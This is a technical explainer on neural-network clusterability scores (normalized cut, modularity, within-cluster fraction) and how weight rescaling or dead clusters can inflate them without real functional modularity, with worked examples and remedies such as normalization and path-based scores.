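# How neural networks can score as clusterable without being modular

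## What clusterability scores measure and what they are meant to show

A clusterability score measures how well a neural network's neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside the groups and weak connections between them. Researchers usually compute it from the network's weights, without running the network on any data. They hope that if a network divides cleanly, each group does a separate job, so that people could study the groups one at a time, or remove one and keep the rest. Some researchers also train networks to score well. However, a network can score very well even if its groups don't do separate jobs.

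The word "modular" has blurred the difference between what clusterability scores measure and what they are meant to show. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) cites a dictionary definition in which each module fulfils some specified function, but then measures strong internal and weak external connectivity, and uses "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably. The paper that superseded it, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), uses safer wording, presenting clusterability as a graph-theoretic analog to modularity.

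### From a network to a weight graph

The simplest kind of network, a multi-layer perceptron, arranges its neurons in layers. Each neuron computes one number. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a *weight*, a positive or negative number specific to that connection, then sums the products and adds another number, the neuron's *bias*. A *ReLU neuron* then replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the last layer's outputs fit a set of examples.

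A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons in a middle layer, two outputs and no biases is enough to work through the arithmetic:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;3x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;-x_1+3x_2)$$

$$y_1=3h_1-h_2,\qquad y_2=h_1+3h_2$$

For the input $x_1=2$, $x_2=0$, the middle neurons give 6 and 0 (the ReLU turns the total of −2 for $h_2$ into zero), and the outputs are 18 and 6.

Filan and colleagues turn such a network into a *weight graph*. Each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, becomes a node. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers if the weight between them is not zero, and its strength is the absolute value of that weight. The graph leaves out neurons that have lost all their weights. In convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, each node is a channel (the output of one filter), and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values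 of the filter weights that link the two channels. The small network above becomes a graph with eight edges, four of strength 3 and four of strength 1.

The graph omits the signs of the weights, the biases and the data. Making the two negative weights positive leaves the graph unchanged, but it changes the outputs for the input (2, 0) from 18 and 6 to 20 and 12. Giving $h_1$ a bias of −7 would make it output zero on that input, again without changing the graph. If $x_2$ were zero in every example the network received, its edges would never carry a signal but would still count in full. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) also tried a graph that does use data, with squared rank correlations between the neurons' activations as edge strengths. Unlike the weight graph, that variant requires running the network on a dataset.

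### Three scores on one graph

Write $A_{ij}$ for the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$. The *degree* of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the *volume* of a cluster $X$ is the sum of its neurons' degrees:

$$d_i=\sum_j A_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{vol}(X)=\sum_{i\in X} d_i$$

In the example, each input and each output has degree 4, and each middle neuron has degree 8. If $x_1$, $h_1$ and $y_1$ form one cluster and $x_2$, $h_2$ and $y_2$ form the other, each cluster has volume 16.

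The *normalized cut*, or n-cut, takes for each cluster the edge strength that leaves it, divides by the cluster's volume, and adds the results. With $\bar X_c$ for all neurons outside cluster $X_c$,

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{\sum_{i\in X_c,\;j\in\bar X_c}A_{ij}}{\mathrm{vol}(X_c)}$$

Low values mean clusterable. Four edges of strength 1 cross between the two clusters, so the n-cut is 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5.

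The n-cut divides by volume because a search for the partition with the smallest total cut often just splits one node off from the rest, as von Luxburg (2007) points out in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. In the example, cutting off $x_1$ alone severs edges of total strength 3 + 1 = 4, exactly as much as the sensible partition severs. But cutting off $x_1$ gives a higher n-cut, 4/4 + 4/28 or about 1.14, because the lone neuron has a volume of only 4 and loses all of it.

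Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut divided by the number of clusters $k$ as a probability. Suppose we cut every edge in the middle, so that each of its two neurons keeps a stub. We then pick a cluster uniformly at random and pick one of its stubs with probability proportional to the stub's strength. The probability that this stub belongs to an edge that crosses the cluster's boundary is n-cut/$k$, which is 0.25 in the example. Their untrained perceptrons, split into 12 clusters, had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so roughly 86% of such picks would cross a boundary. This means the connections in those networks are spread almost evenly across the clusters.

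Neither the n-cut nor this probability can be compared across different values of $k$. For networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then pruned until 90% of the weights were zero, the mean n-cut was 2.00 with 4 clusters, 4.56 with 7 and 7.14 with 10. Dividing by $k$ gives 0.50, 0.65 and 0.71. Both values rise because a finer partition cuts more edges, not because the networks are more interconnected. Comparing values from different papers also requires checking the definition, since von Luxburg includes a factor of ½ in the n-cut and Filan and colleagues do not.

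*Graph modularity*, $Q$, comes from Newman's work on networks of all kinds. It compares the edge strength inside clusters with what chance would put there, and *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) describes the chance model as a random network in which every node keeps its degree. *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015) gives the formula cluster by cluster. With edge strengths in place of edge counts, $m$ for the total strength of all edges and $E_c$ for the strength inside cluster $c$, it reads

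$$Q=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\left[\frac{E_c}{m}-\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(X_c)}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

A high $Q$ means the network is clusterable, and zero means the clustering is no better than chance. The example has a total strength of 16, of which 12 lies inside clusters, and each cluster has half of the total volume, so $Q$ = 12/16 − (¼ + ¼) = 0.25.

The third score is the *within-cluster fraction*, $C$. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, wanted a score that suits real-valued weights, that gradient descent can optimize, and that punishes large weights between clusters more than proportionally. They square the weights and take the share inside clusters, one weight matrix at a time:

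$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}[i\text{ and }j\text{ in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight between neuron $i$ of one layer and neuron $j$ of the next. For the matrix between the inputs and the middle layer, $C$ is (9 + 9)/(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 0.9, and it is the same for the second matrix. If all weights had equal strength and the $k$ clusters were the same size, $C$ would be $1/k$, because $k$ of the matrix's $k^2$ blocks lie inside clusters.

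The table varies the example's weights and keeps the two clusters as they are.

| Strength of weights inside / between clusters | n-cut | $Q$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 / 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 3 / 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, the n-cut and $Q$ are halfway between no structure and complete separation, while $C$ has covered four-fifths of the distance because of the squaring. A $C$ of 0.9 therefore sounds better than it is, since a quarter of the edge strength still crosses between clusters. The n-cut and $Q$ agree here because the clusters have equal volumes, which makes $Q = 1 - 1/k - \text{n-cut}/k$. They differ when one cluster is much larger than another.

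Doubling every weight changes none of these scores, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* notes for the n-cut. Rescaling only some of the weights can change every score, and in a ReLU network some of these rescalings do not change the function the network computes.

### From a score to a training objective

The n-cut presupposes a partition, and finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search on anything but a tiny network. Filan and colleagues use *spectral clustering* instead, which solves a relaxed version of the problem. Suppose each neuron $i$ gets a number $f_i$. The ratio

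$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i f_i^2}$$

is small when neurons with strong edges between them have similar numbers. If the numbers take only two values, one for each cluster, and the values are set so that the clusters balance, this ratio equals the n-cut. Spectral clustering drops the restriction to two values, and the problem becomes ordinary linear algebra. With $D$ for the diagonal matrix of degrees, the solutions are the eigenvectors of the *normalized Laplacian*, $L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}(D-A)$, and the ratio for each of them is its eigenvalue.

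The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it can't separate them. The eigenvector with the second smallest eigenvalue shows how to split the neurons into two groups. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the eigenvector for 0.5 assigns +1 to $x_1$, $h_1$ and $y_1$ and −1 to the other three neurons. These two groups are exactly the clusters, and the eigenvalue equals their n-cut. To find $k$ clusters, the algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses each neuron's entries in them as its coordinates, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

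Spectral clustering rarely works as well on larger graphs. Von Luxburg stresses that the quality of its result is not guaranteed, and describes ladder-shaped graphs on which a closely related algorithm cuts more edges as the ladder grows, although cutting two would be enough. Filan and colleagues report the n-cut of the partition that the algorithm found, which may not be the lowest possible for the network.

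The eigenvalues can also serve as a training objective. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces of the graph, so a $k$th eigenvalue close to zero indicates a graph that nearly falls into $k$ pieces. Theorems called Cheeger inequalities make this link precise. In their experiment, Filan and colleagues add the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, each with a coefficient of 0.1. If no two eigenvalues coincide, each has a derivative with respect to every weight, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it. In the small example, strengthening one edge between clusters by a tiny $\varepsilon$ raises the second eigenvalue by $3\varepsilon/32$, and strengthening an edge inside a cluster lowers it by $\varepsilon/32$. Training therefore moves the weights between clusters towards zero and, more gently, increases the weights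 inside them. Nobody chooses the clusters beforehand; they form where the weights connecting them are already weak. After each step, Filan and colleagues also reset every hidden neuron to a standard scale, since otherwise rescaling alone could lower the penalty.

Golechha and colleagues go about it the other way round. They fix the clusters before training, as four contiguous blocks of equal size in each layer they treat, and reward $C$ for those blocks:

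$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\lambda\sum_{\ell}C_\ell$$

The first term is the usual error on the task, the sum runs over the chosen weight matrices, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score matters. The blocks are arbitrary. Choosing the starting partition with a clustering algorithm gave a small advantage that disappeared in training. This makes sense because neurons in a layer with random initial weights are interchangeable, so one partition is as good as another. Both this method and the eigenvalue penalty raise their scores, but here the pull on a weight between blocks is proportional to that weight and fades as it shrinks, while the eigenvalue penalty keeps pulling at full strength.

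The objective of Golechha and colleagues covers only the matrices chosen for scoring. For clusters to run through several layers, the output clusters of one matrix must also match the input clusters of the next.

### What separate functions would require

A network may have several jobs, such as recognizing ships and recognizing trucks. A cluster is functionally separate for one of them if it passes three tests that use *ablation*, the switching off of neurons. The cluster is necessary if switching it off ruins the job, and sufficient if the job stays intact when every other cluster is switched off. The third test is that switching the cluster off leaves the other jobs intact, which shows that the other jobs don't depend on it.

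No single test can replace the others. A cluster that is necessary but not sufficient may be one step in a computation that runs through the whole network. If a cluster is sufficient but not necessary, another part of the network duplicates its function, so removing the cluster would not remove the ability. A cluster that contains the entire working network is necessary and sufficient for every job, and only the last test detects this.

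Suppose that in the small network, producing $y_1$ is one job and producing $y_2$ is another, and that $x_1=x_2=1$. Both outputs are 10. Without $h_2$, $y_1$ is 12 and $y_2$ is 4. Without $h_1$, they are −2 and 6. Each middle neuron matters most to the output in its own cluster, but removing it also changes the other output. Deleting the crossing weights prevents this. Both outputs are then 9, and switching off $h_2$ leaves $y_1$ at 9 while $y_2$ drops to 0. In this case, the change that raises the clusterability score also separates the two jobs, which is why the score is attractive as a measure of modularity.

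Researchers have put the requirement in several ways. Hod and colleagues describe an ideal network in which every sub-task is necessary for good performance, a single set of neurons carries out each sub-task, and each set carries out only one. Golechha and colleagues test the first two conditions directly by silencing one cluster (their "OFF" intervention) or all the others ("ON"). Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply that standard to artificial networks and count damage to other abilities against a proposed division.

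Their results also show that a poor result on any clusterability score based on the weight graph does not prove that functions are entangled. Clusters in a weight graph consist of whole neurons, but functions can be separable along linear combinations of neurons instead. In recurrent networks with tanh neurons (a smooth alternative to ReLU), an index of double dissociation between two unrelated tasks was 0.00 when they assigned whole neurons to the tasks and 0.47 when they assigned linear combinations of neurons.

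People want functional separation for two practical reasons, the older of which is interpretation. Filan and colleagues argue that if clusters work independently, an analyst can inspect each one separately and combine the findings, instead of tracing every interaction in the network. Even imperfect separation may help with this.

Removing knowledge from a network is more demanding. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explains that large language models store hazardous knowledge, such as cyberattack techniques, in the same parameters as general knowledge. Once a developer has released the weights, others can strip away external safeguards, and further training can bring back knowledge that earlier methods only suppressed. If a component held the hazardous knowledge and nothing else, the developer could leave it out of the public version.

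Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, built something close to that. They reserved some neurons and attention heads for a target subject. Texts labelled as belonging to that subject updated only the reserved parameters, which were switched off during training on texts labelled as other subjects. The rest of the model therefore learned to work without them, which turns the third test into a training procedure. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. With biology as the target, in a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, it then took 92 million tokens (word fragments) of further training on biology to bring performance on the subject back to the baseline. With a standard method of unlearning after training, it took only 13 million.

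That method relies on text labeled by subject, whereas a clusterability objective needs no labels. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to list the jobs in advance, but this also means that nothing in the objective ties any cluster to any job.

### Degenerate solutions

A *degenerate solution* is a setting of the weights that gives a network a good clusterability score without functional separation. The term covers two situations that need different remedies.

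Sometimes a network's clusterability score rises even though its output for every possible input stays the same. Rescaling is the standard case. Filan and colleagues write that such changes do not make a network "any more modular in any real sense". The increase is an artefact of how the score is calculated from the weights, and a better normalization can remove it.

In other networks the structure is real, because training has eliminated the weights between clusters and rescaling cannot restore them. Even then, the clusters may not be functional modules. For example, a layer can be divided into four blocks, each connected only to its own block in the next layer, with every block gathering a little evidence about every class and the output layer adding it up. $C$ is 1 for the matrix between the two layers, but no block has a distinct function. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) argue in *Sparse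 Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that a network can consist of modules and still represent information in a redundant or entangled way, and they criticize the clusterability objective in particular for this. Golechha and colleagues themselves concluded that their clusters specialized no more than those of ordinary networks, although the circuits behind individual classes did get smaller. Smaller circuits are useful for interpretation, but they do not make a cluster removable. Detecting this problem requires a test of function, since the sparsity is real and normalization has nothing to correct.

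Sparse structure and specialization sometimes occur together. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small ReLU networks on five arithmetic rules with a penalty on the total size of the weights. When they kept only the weights that mattered for one rule and disabled the rest, the network could still apply that rule but did worse on the others. However, they identified those weights by disabling them one at a time and measuring the effect on each rule, rather than by clustering a graph.

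## Proof by construction: rescaling weights without changing the function

A ReLU neuron has a symmetry that makes it possible to improve a network's clusterability score without changing anything the network does. Multiply the neuron's incoming weights and its bias by a positive number $c$, and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. The neuron's output becomes $c$ times as large, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase exactly. With $w$ for the incoming weights, $b$ for the bias and $v$ for an outgoing weight, the proof takes one line:

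$$\frac{v}{c}\max(0,\;c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=\frac{v}{c}\,c\,\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)=v\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)$$

The middle step works because multiplying a total by a positive number never changes its sign. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) lists leaky ReLUs, maxout networks and purely linear networks as other cases that allow it. It fails for tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. Every hidden neuron can have its own $c$, so a network with 500 hidden neurons has 500 independent scaling factors that change its weights without changing its function.

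The networks in the examples below are constructions. Nobody trained them, and they show what the scores permit, not what training does.

### Lowering the normalized cut

Take two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs, with no biases and every weight of size 1:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)$$

$$y_1=h_1+h_2,\qquad y_2=h_1-h_2$$

All eight edges of the weight graph have strength 1, so the edge strengths don't separate the neurons into clusters. The n-cut of any division into two groups is at least the second eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian, which is 1 here.

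Now multiply the incoming weights of $h_1$ by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. Do the reverse for $h_2$. Put both inputs in a cluster with $h_1$, and both outputs in a cluster with $h_2$. The four edges inside the clusters now have strength $c$, and the four edges between them have strength $1/c$. Each cluster has a volume of $4c+4/c$, so

$$\text{n-cut}=2\cdot\frac{4/c}{4c+4/c}=\frac{2}{1+c^2}$$

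| $c$ | Strength of edges inside / between | n-cut | $Q$ | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 / 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 / 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 36.4 |
| 10 | 10 / 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 400 |

For the input (2, 1), the outputs are 4 and 2 in every row. At $c=10$ the middle neurons give 30 and 0.1 instead of 3 and 1, and the outgoing weights of 0.1 and 10 scale these back to 3 and 1. Spectral clustering would find this partition, because the second eigenvalue is also $2/(1+c^2)$ and its eigenvector is +1 on one cluster and −1 on the other. A penalty on that eigenvalue therefore falls along with the n-cut.

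These clusters make no sense as modules. One contains all the inputs and the other all the outputs, so everything the network computes has to cross from one to the other. Each path from an input to an output has one edge of strength $c$ and one of strength $1/c$, and the weak edge is always the one that crosses. If you delete the four weak edges at $c=10$, the n-cut drops to 0, its best possible value, but the network outputs zero for every input.

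Rescaling is spurious in a strong sense, since it preserves the result of every ablation as well as the function of the intact network. For the input (2, 1), switching off $h_1$ changes the outputs to 1 and −1, and switching off $h_2$ changes them to 3 and 3, whatever the value of $c$. The same holds for any ReLU network, because it is still a ReLU network with some neurons switched off, so rescaling the remaining neurons can't change its outputs.

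The same trick works in a network of any size with one hidden layer. Split the hidden neurons into two groups, scale up the incoming weights of one group and the outgoing weights of the other, and scale down each group's remaining weights to compensate. This can bring the n-cut as close to zero as you like. With two hidden layers, rescaling whole layers is enough. For example, if each layer has two neurons and all weights have size 1, multiply the first and last weight matrices by $c$ and divide the middle one by $c^2$. The n-cut between the front half and the back half is then $2/(1+2c^3)$, which falls from 0.67 at $c=1$ to 0.001 at $c=10$.

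Dinh and colleagues used the same symmetry to criticize measures of flatness. A popular hypothesis held that networks generalize well to new data when training ends in a "flat" minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. They multiplied one weight matrix by a number and divided the next by it. This made the curvature of the loss in its sharpest direction as large as they wanted, while the network's predictions, and so its performance on new data, stayed the same. They concluded that such measures of flatness can't explain generalization by themselves. An n-cut computed from raw weights has the same defect, and if it is part of the training objective, gradient descent can also push the weights toward a rescaling that improves the n-cut.

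### Raising the within-cluster fraction

The within-cluster fraction $C$ is more robust in that multiplying a whole matrix by a constant does not change it, because $C$ compares weights only with other weights in the same matrix. In the example with two hidden layers, every weight of the middle matrix runs between clusters, so $C$ for that matrix is 0 at every value of $c$.

But $C$ does respond when neurons in the same layer get different factors. It is a weighted average of a fraction that each neuron has on its own, namely the share of its squared incoming weight that comes from inside its cluster. The weights in this average are the neurons' total squared incoming weights. Suppose one neuron has a share of 90% and another has 50%, with equal totals. Then $C$ is 0.70. Scale the first neuron's incoming weights up tenfold and the second's down tenfold, with the usual compensation in their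 outgoing weights, and the totals change by factors of 100 and 1/100:

$$C=\frac{0.9\cdot100+0.5\cdot0.01}{100+0.01}\approx0.90$$

Neither neuron has become any more clustered. The second one, which still gets half its squared weight from outside, has just stopped counting.

Rescaling the neurons on one side of a matrix can't lift $C$ above the share of the most clustered neuron. If there are hidden neurons on both sides, this ceiling disappears. Consider a matrix of 64 by 64 weights divided into four clusters, the size of the fully connected layer that Golechha and colleagues clustered in their image classifier. Let all 4,096 weights have the same size, so that $C$ is 0.25, no better than chance. Choose one cluster. Multiply the outgoing weights of its 16 neurons in the first layer by $c$, and the incoming weights of its 16 neurons in the second layer by $c$, and compensate on the far side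 of each layer. The weights inside the chosen cluster grow by $c^2$, those that touch it on only one side grow by $c$, and the rest stay as they were. After squaring,

$$C=\frac{c^4+3}{c^4+6c^2+9}$$

At $c=10$ this is 0.94. Three quarters of the connections still run between clusters, and they carry the same signals as before.

Training on $C$ favors this kind of rescaling. In the example with two neurons, scaling up the first neuron by 1% raises $C$ by 0.002 without changing the task loss. This effect disappears once all neurons have equal shares. The gradient of $C$ also directly shrinks the weights between clusters, so how much each effect contributes to a trained network's score is an empirical question.

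### Holding the scale fixed during training

Filan and colleagues saw the problem when they designed their eigenvalue penalty. In an appendix, they write that "regularizing for clusterability will induce these transformations". They reason that clustering gets easier when more weights are close to zero, because the algorithm can cut the weak edges and keep the strong ones. This agrees with the example above, where each 1% increase in $c$ near $c=1$ lowers the second eigenvalue by about 0.01 without changing the task loss.

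Ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, discourages this rescaling, since the sum rises from 8 to 400 as $c$ goes from 1 to 10, but it is too weak to prevent it. Suppose that training minimizes 0.1 times the second eigenvalue (the coefficient Filan and colleagues used) plus 0.00005 times the sum of squared weights (the strength they used for weight decay in other experiments). In the small example, the minimum is at $c\approx5.5$, where the n-cut is about 0.06.

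They therefore remove the freedom altogether. After each gradient step, their Algorithm 2 goes through the hidden layers from front to back and does the following for every neuron:

1. It joins the neuron's incoming weights and its bias into one vector and computes the length $r$ of that vector (the square root of the sum of squares).
2. If $r$ is not zero, it multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by $\sqrt2/r$, which brings the length to $\sqrt2$.
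3. It multiplies the neuron's outgoing weights by $r/\sqrt2$, which keeps the function the same.

A neuron with $r=0$ always outputs zero, so the function doesn't change when the last step sets the neuron's outgoing weights to zero too. This removes the neuron from the weight graph. The value $\sqrt2$ comes from He initialization, a common way of drawing the starting weights of ReLU networks. This method gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, so the squared length of a neuron's incoming weights starts at about 2.

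In the example at $c=10$, the incoming weights of $h_1$ are both 10, so $r=10\sqrt2$. The algorithm multiplies them by 1/10 and the outgoing weights, which are 0.1, by 10. The incoming weights of $h_2$ have size 0.1, so $r=0.1\sqrt2$. The algorithm multiplies them by 10 and shrinks the outgoing weights from 10 to 1. This returns all eight weights to size 1 and the n-cut to 1.

The same rule would prevent rescaling from changing $C$. If all the neurons in a layer have incoming weights of the same length, $C$ is a plain average of their individual shares, so the two neurons with 90% and 50% give 0.70 however they were rescaled before the rule was applied.

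More generally, any two networks without dead neurons that differ only by rescaling have identical weights after Algorithm 2, and so identical scores. However, if a network has biases, each neuron's bias counts towards the length but not towards the graph, so training can still shrink a neuron's incoming weights by enlarging its bias.

Filan and colleagues report no training run that used the penalty without the normalization. Their claim that the penalty will induce rescaling is a well-founded prediction, but they don't measure how much rescaling would occur during training.

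### Rescaling to a different standard form

Fixing the length of each neuron's incoming weights is one way to choose a single network from all those that rescaling connects. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, instead choose the one with the smallest total weight norm. For a neuron whose incoming weights have norm $L$ and whose outgoing weights have norm $R$, their method multiplies the incoming weights by $\sqrt{R/L}$ and divides the outgoing weights by the same number, so that both norms equal $\sqrt{LR}$. In the example at $c=10$, the factor for $h_1$ is $\sqrt{0.1/10}=0.1$, which again restores all weights to 1.

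In deeper networks, balancing one layer disturbs its neighbours, so the method has to cycle through the layers repeatedly. Stock and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique result if every hidden neuron has at least one incoming and one outgoing connection. Heavily pruned networks can violate that condition, so neurons that have lost all their incoming or all their outgoing connections need to be removed first. The method rescales biases along with the weights but doesn't include them in the norm.

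Algorithm 2 finishes in a single pass because it moves any leftover scale into the last weight matrix, but this can affect the n-cut. For example, multiplying both outputs of the small network by 10 doesn't change how the network divides into parts. Algorithm 2 then leaves the incoming weights at 1 and the outgoing weights at 10, which raises the n-cut of the partition used above to 1.20. Equi-normalization gives every weight the size $\sqrt{10}$, so the n-cut stays at 1. Either standard form blocks the rescaling trick, but scores computed under different standard forms aren't comparable.

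The normalization takes little computation. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, Stock and colleagues count 12 million numbers accessed per normalization, compared with 636 million for batch normalization, which standardizes activations instead of weights. The network's architecture limits the method more than computation does, because skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers unchanged, tie the scales of different layers together. The method needs skip connections with their own weights, and its results on the deeper ResNet-50 were unsatisfactory.

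Normalizing during training also changes what the network learns, even though each normalization leaves the function unchanged. In the example at $c=10$, an incoming weight of $h_1$ is ten times as large as before and its gradient on the task is ten times smaller, so a gradient step changes it by a hundredth of the previous proportion. The same step changes an outgoing weight by a hundred times the previous proportion. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) took networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons, picked 2,000 neurons at random and rescaled each by a random factor, typically around 10. The starting function was the same, but standard gradient descent did much worse from the rescaled weights, in many cases so badly that its errors were outside the plotted range.

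A well-chosen rescaling can instead speed up training. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) rescaled networks once, before training, and matched the baseline's accuracy on the image collection CIFAR-10 in 1.5 times fewer epochs (passes through the training data). They use "teleportation" for methods that take an ordinary training step and then jump to an equivalent set of weights, which also describes Algorithm 2. Stock and colleagues also rescale the optimizer's momentum, its running average of past gradients, after each jump, whereas Algorithm 2 adjusts only weights and biases.

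In clusterability experiments, the control networks should therefore go through the same normalization as the networks trained with the penalty. Otherwise the two groups differ in both penalty and normalization, and either could cause a difference in accuracy or structure. Filan and colleagues describe the normalization only as part of applying the penalty.

### Scores that rescaling cannot change

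A more thorough remedy is to build the score from quantities that rescaling cannot change. Neyshabur and colleagues describe a network by its *paths*, the routes from an input to an output, and assign each path the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its incoming weights by $c$ and its outgoing weights by $1/c$, so the product along any path through it stays the same. The small example has eight paths, and each product has size 1 for every value of $c$. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends this description to a broad class of ReLU networks and confirms that rescaling individual neurons never changes it.

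Listing the paths is out of the question for real networks. ResNet-18 has about $10^{53}$ of them, as Lebeurrier and colleagues calculate. Sums over paths are easy, however. Let $F_i$ be the total strength of all paths from the inputs to neuron $i$, and $B_j$ the total strength of all paths from neuron $j$ to the outputs, using absolute values. One pass forwards through the network gives every $F_i$, and one pass backwards gives every $B_j$. In a network without biases, the strength of all paths that use the edge from $i$ to $j$ is then

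$$P_{ij}=F_i\,|W_{ij}|\,B_j$$

(With biases, additional paths start at hidden neurons.) *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity to decide which weights to prune. The quantity can also be used as the edge strength in a weight graph. In the example, the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ gets $1\cdot c\cdot(2/c)=2$, and the edge from $h_1$ to $y_1$ gets $2c\cdot(1/c)\cdot1=2$. The other six edges also get 2, so the n-cut is 1 for every $c$. For $C$, the analogous step is to use squared weights throughout. The matrix with four clusters then keeps its score of 0.25, provided its neurons started with equal path totals on their far sides.

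Pruning experiments by Gonon and colleagues show that the difference matters outside toy examples. On a ResNet-18 trained to classify photographs, pruning by path strength and pruning by plain weight size gave the same accuracy when between 10% and 80% of the weights were removed. The researchers then rescaled neurons at random before pruning. Pruning by path strength removed the same weights as before, but pruning by weight size removed different ones, and accuracy dropped sharply. The raw sizes of a trained network's weights are evidently unreliable after a person or a penalty has changed the scale.

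Computing path strengths for all the weights of ResNet-18 took 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for weight sizes. This difference is negligible when scoring a finished network. A training penalty would add more computation, because each step would also have to differentiate the path calculation. It would also act differently from an ordinary penalty, because every path strength depends on weights in other layers. The easiest way to weaken an edge between clusters may therefore be to change weights far away from it. The framework of Gonon and colleagues doesn't cover attention, which transformers use to move information between positions in a text.

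Path-SGD is an optimizer that adjusts the step size of each weight using sums over paths, so that two networks that differ only by rescaling remain equivalent throughout training. With batches of 100 examples, this adds about 1% to the running time. The equivalence holds only if the loss doesn't change under rescaling. If the loss includes an n-cut computed from raw weights, its gradient still drives rescaling whichever optimizer is used, so Path-SGD is not a substitute for an invariant score.

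Path products also have limitations. Like the weight graph, they leave out the data. They are also invariant only under rescaling, and as Stock and colleagues point out, other changes to the weights can preserve the function too. Suppose that all eight weights in the small network are +1. Then $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, and each output is their sum. If we change the output weights so that $y_1 = 2h_1$ and $y_2 = 2h_2$, the function stays the same, but the path products change, and the n-cut for the clusters $\{x_1,h_1,y_1\}$ and $\{x_2,h_2,y_2\}$ falls from 1 to 0.5.

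This time the better score is justified, because switching off $h_1$ halved both outputs before the change, whereas afterwards it sets $y_1$ to zero and leaves $y_2$ intact. A clusterability score should therefore be unaffected by rescaling, but not by every change that preserves the function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a representation of networks that is unaffected by a wider class of changes, including those that exploit linear dependence between neurons' activations. Such a representation may well make a network easier to interpret, but a score computed on it would presumably be the same for both versions of this network, even though only one has a removable part.

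Golechha and colleagues describe neither a normalization nor an invariant version of $C$. Their ReLU image networks have no biases, so the symmetry applies exactly. They list weight decay for a small transformer but not for the image networks. This doesn't show that rescaling produced their high scores. Anyone with the trained weights could find out by rescaling every hidden neuron's incoming weights to the same length, compensating in the outgoing weights, and recomputing $C$.

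## Proof by construction: dead, isolated and dominant clusters

Fixing the scale of the weights stops a network from gaining clusterability through rescaling, but a network can also score well because some of its clusters contribute nothing to its output. In most of the networks below, the clusters really are separate, since no weights connect them and rescaling cannot create any. But one cluster produces all or nearly all of the output, so there is little to study separately or remove. These networks were again constructed rather than trained.

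### Clusters without weights

A neuron that has lost all its weights has degree zero. If a cluster contains only such neurons, no edge leaves it and its volume is zero, so its term in the n-cut is 0/0. The normalized Laplacian is also undefined, because it divides by each neuron's degree. Any fixed value for 0/0 would be arbitrary. In a network with one live cluster and three dead ones, counting 0/0 as 0 gives an n-cut of 0, the best possible score, while counting it as 1 gives 3.

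Filan and colleagues leave dead neurons out of their weight graph, which avoids the problem. Spectral clustering then has to divide the live neurons into $k$ groups, and the dead ones can't improve the score.

This only removes neurons that have no weights. A neuron may have kept its incoming weights but lost its outgoing ones, so that nothing uses its output. Another may have all its weights but a bias so negative that it outputs zero on every real input. Both neurons still have edges and volume. The path strengths described above remove the first neuron's edges, because an edge that lies on no path from an input to an output gets a strength of zero. Finding the second neuron requires running the network on data.

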